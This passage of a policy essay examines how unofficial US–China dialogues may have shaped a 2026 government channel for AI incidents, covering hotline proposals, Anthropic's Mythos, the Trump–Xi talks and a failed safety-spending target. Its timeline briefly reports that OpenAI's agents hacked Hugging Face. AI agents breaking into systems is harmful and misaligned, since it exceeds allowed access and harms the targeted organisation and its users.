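| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chinese foreign ministry | Asked countries to act together against terrorists' use of AI |
| September 2024 | IDAIS scientists, Venice | Asked for incident reporting and emergency agreements |
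| January 2026 | Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Proposed AI "hotlines" and shared information on attackers |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Withheld Claude Mythos from the public after it found serious software flaws |
| April 2026 | IDAIS scientists, London | Warned that unskilled attackers would soon gain some of a state's cyber abilities |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreed to official talks on AI |
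| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Hacked Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | Both governments | Confirmed a channel for AI incidents |

*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) summarizes the Venice proposal, under which many countries' safety authorities would agree on model registration and emergency preparations. The closest forerunner of the 2026 channel was a proposal by Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, which Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's site, dates to 29 January 2026. Building on remarks Kahl had made at the dialogue's latest round, Chan proposed that the United States and China agree on safety guidelines, so that attackers couldn't simply choose the country with the laxer models. He also proposed that they share details of people who had tried to misuse a model, including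 the prompts they used.

Chan's hotline was meant for a case in which a terrorist group attacks one country's power grid and makes the attack appear to come from the other. If the two governments could talk quickly, they might establish who was responsible before either retaliated. Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, liked Chan's proposals but doubted they would be enough, because laboratories and computers are much harder to monitor than missiles. Qi Haotian of Peking University supported the proposals and advised starting small, for example with limits on what models output about chemical and biological weapons.

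The Chinese team followed up in March, when the Tsinghua center published six essays on misuse by non-state actors, drawing on talks in Munich in February with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. Xiao argued in her essay that cooperation on this problem could help build trust where there is little. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, she asked the two countries to strengthen "communication channels regarding major AI incidents", which is close to what the White House announced that September.

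The unofficial proposals came first and the wording is similar, but the wording is also ordinary. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the American and Chinese militaries already have a telephone link, though Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military didn't connect the US defense secretary's call during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. A diplomat who had never heard of Track II would have thought of a hotline. The Chinese government had also asked for joint action against terrorists' use of AI more than two years before Chan did.

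Anthropic's announcement of Mythos explains the timing of the presidents' discussion of AI better than any paper does. Nothing official followed Chan's proposal for more than two months. Then Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, and five weeks later the two presidents were discussing AI. Singer wrote on the eve of the summit that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exposed weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had told American banks to prepare for attacks. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* also named Mythos as the reason AI safety was "suddenly back on the bilateral agenda". ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities saw closed American models such as Mythos as a national security risk.

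In a CNBC interview during the summit, Bessent said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead", according to Clawdbytes (2026). He had an interest in saying so, but nobody in the Trump administration has offered an account that includes the scholars.

Summits also put pressure on officials to have something to announce. Ryan Hass said on the Brookings podcast that when Trump and Xi promised talks in May, knowing they would meet again in September, they created an expectation of some progress in between. Kimmel, who spent years as an American diplomat, notes that officials sometimes want talks mainly to have something agreeable to put in the final document. An incident channel suits this purpose because it sounds serious and requires little of either government.

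Still, the episode resembles the "ripe" moments that Peter Jones described, when a government is looking for ideas. Mythos would explain why the governments acted in 2026, and the unofficial papers might explain some of what they chose. Any such influence should appear in the details, which the governments haven't published. Qi has proposed a list of facts to exchange in an emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose common definitions, notification procedures and a joint review after each incident, modelled on the agreement under which the two navies and air forces discuss dangerous encounters. If the governments publish procedures that closely follow either proposal, the case for influence will be much stronger.

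### A third of the budget

Governments ignored some of the dialogues' proposals, and a convener who lists only the successes will make any dialogue look influential. The clearest failure is the scientists' request that at least a third of AI research money, private and public, go to safety. They first made it near Oxford in 2023 and repeated it in part in Beijing and Venice.

No government has required companies to spend a third, or anything like it, and none has set that target for its own research. Companies didn't volunteer either. OpenAI had promised in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the responsible team the following May. The London signatories dropped the target in 2026. (Their other early request, that developers register powerful models, is harder to judge, because China was already making companies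 register some algorithms in 2022.)

The request had the same famous signatories as the red lines and reached the same Chinese officials, but it required a larger sacrifice. A company that moved a third of its researchers to safety would develop better models more slowly, and a government that forced its companies to do so would fear that the other country's companies would overtake them. The Lima statement, the frameworks and the incident channel required nothing comparable of either government. A spending rule would also have needed a definition of safety research, which is hard to write and which the scientists never supplied.
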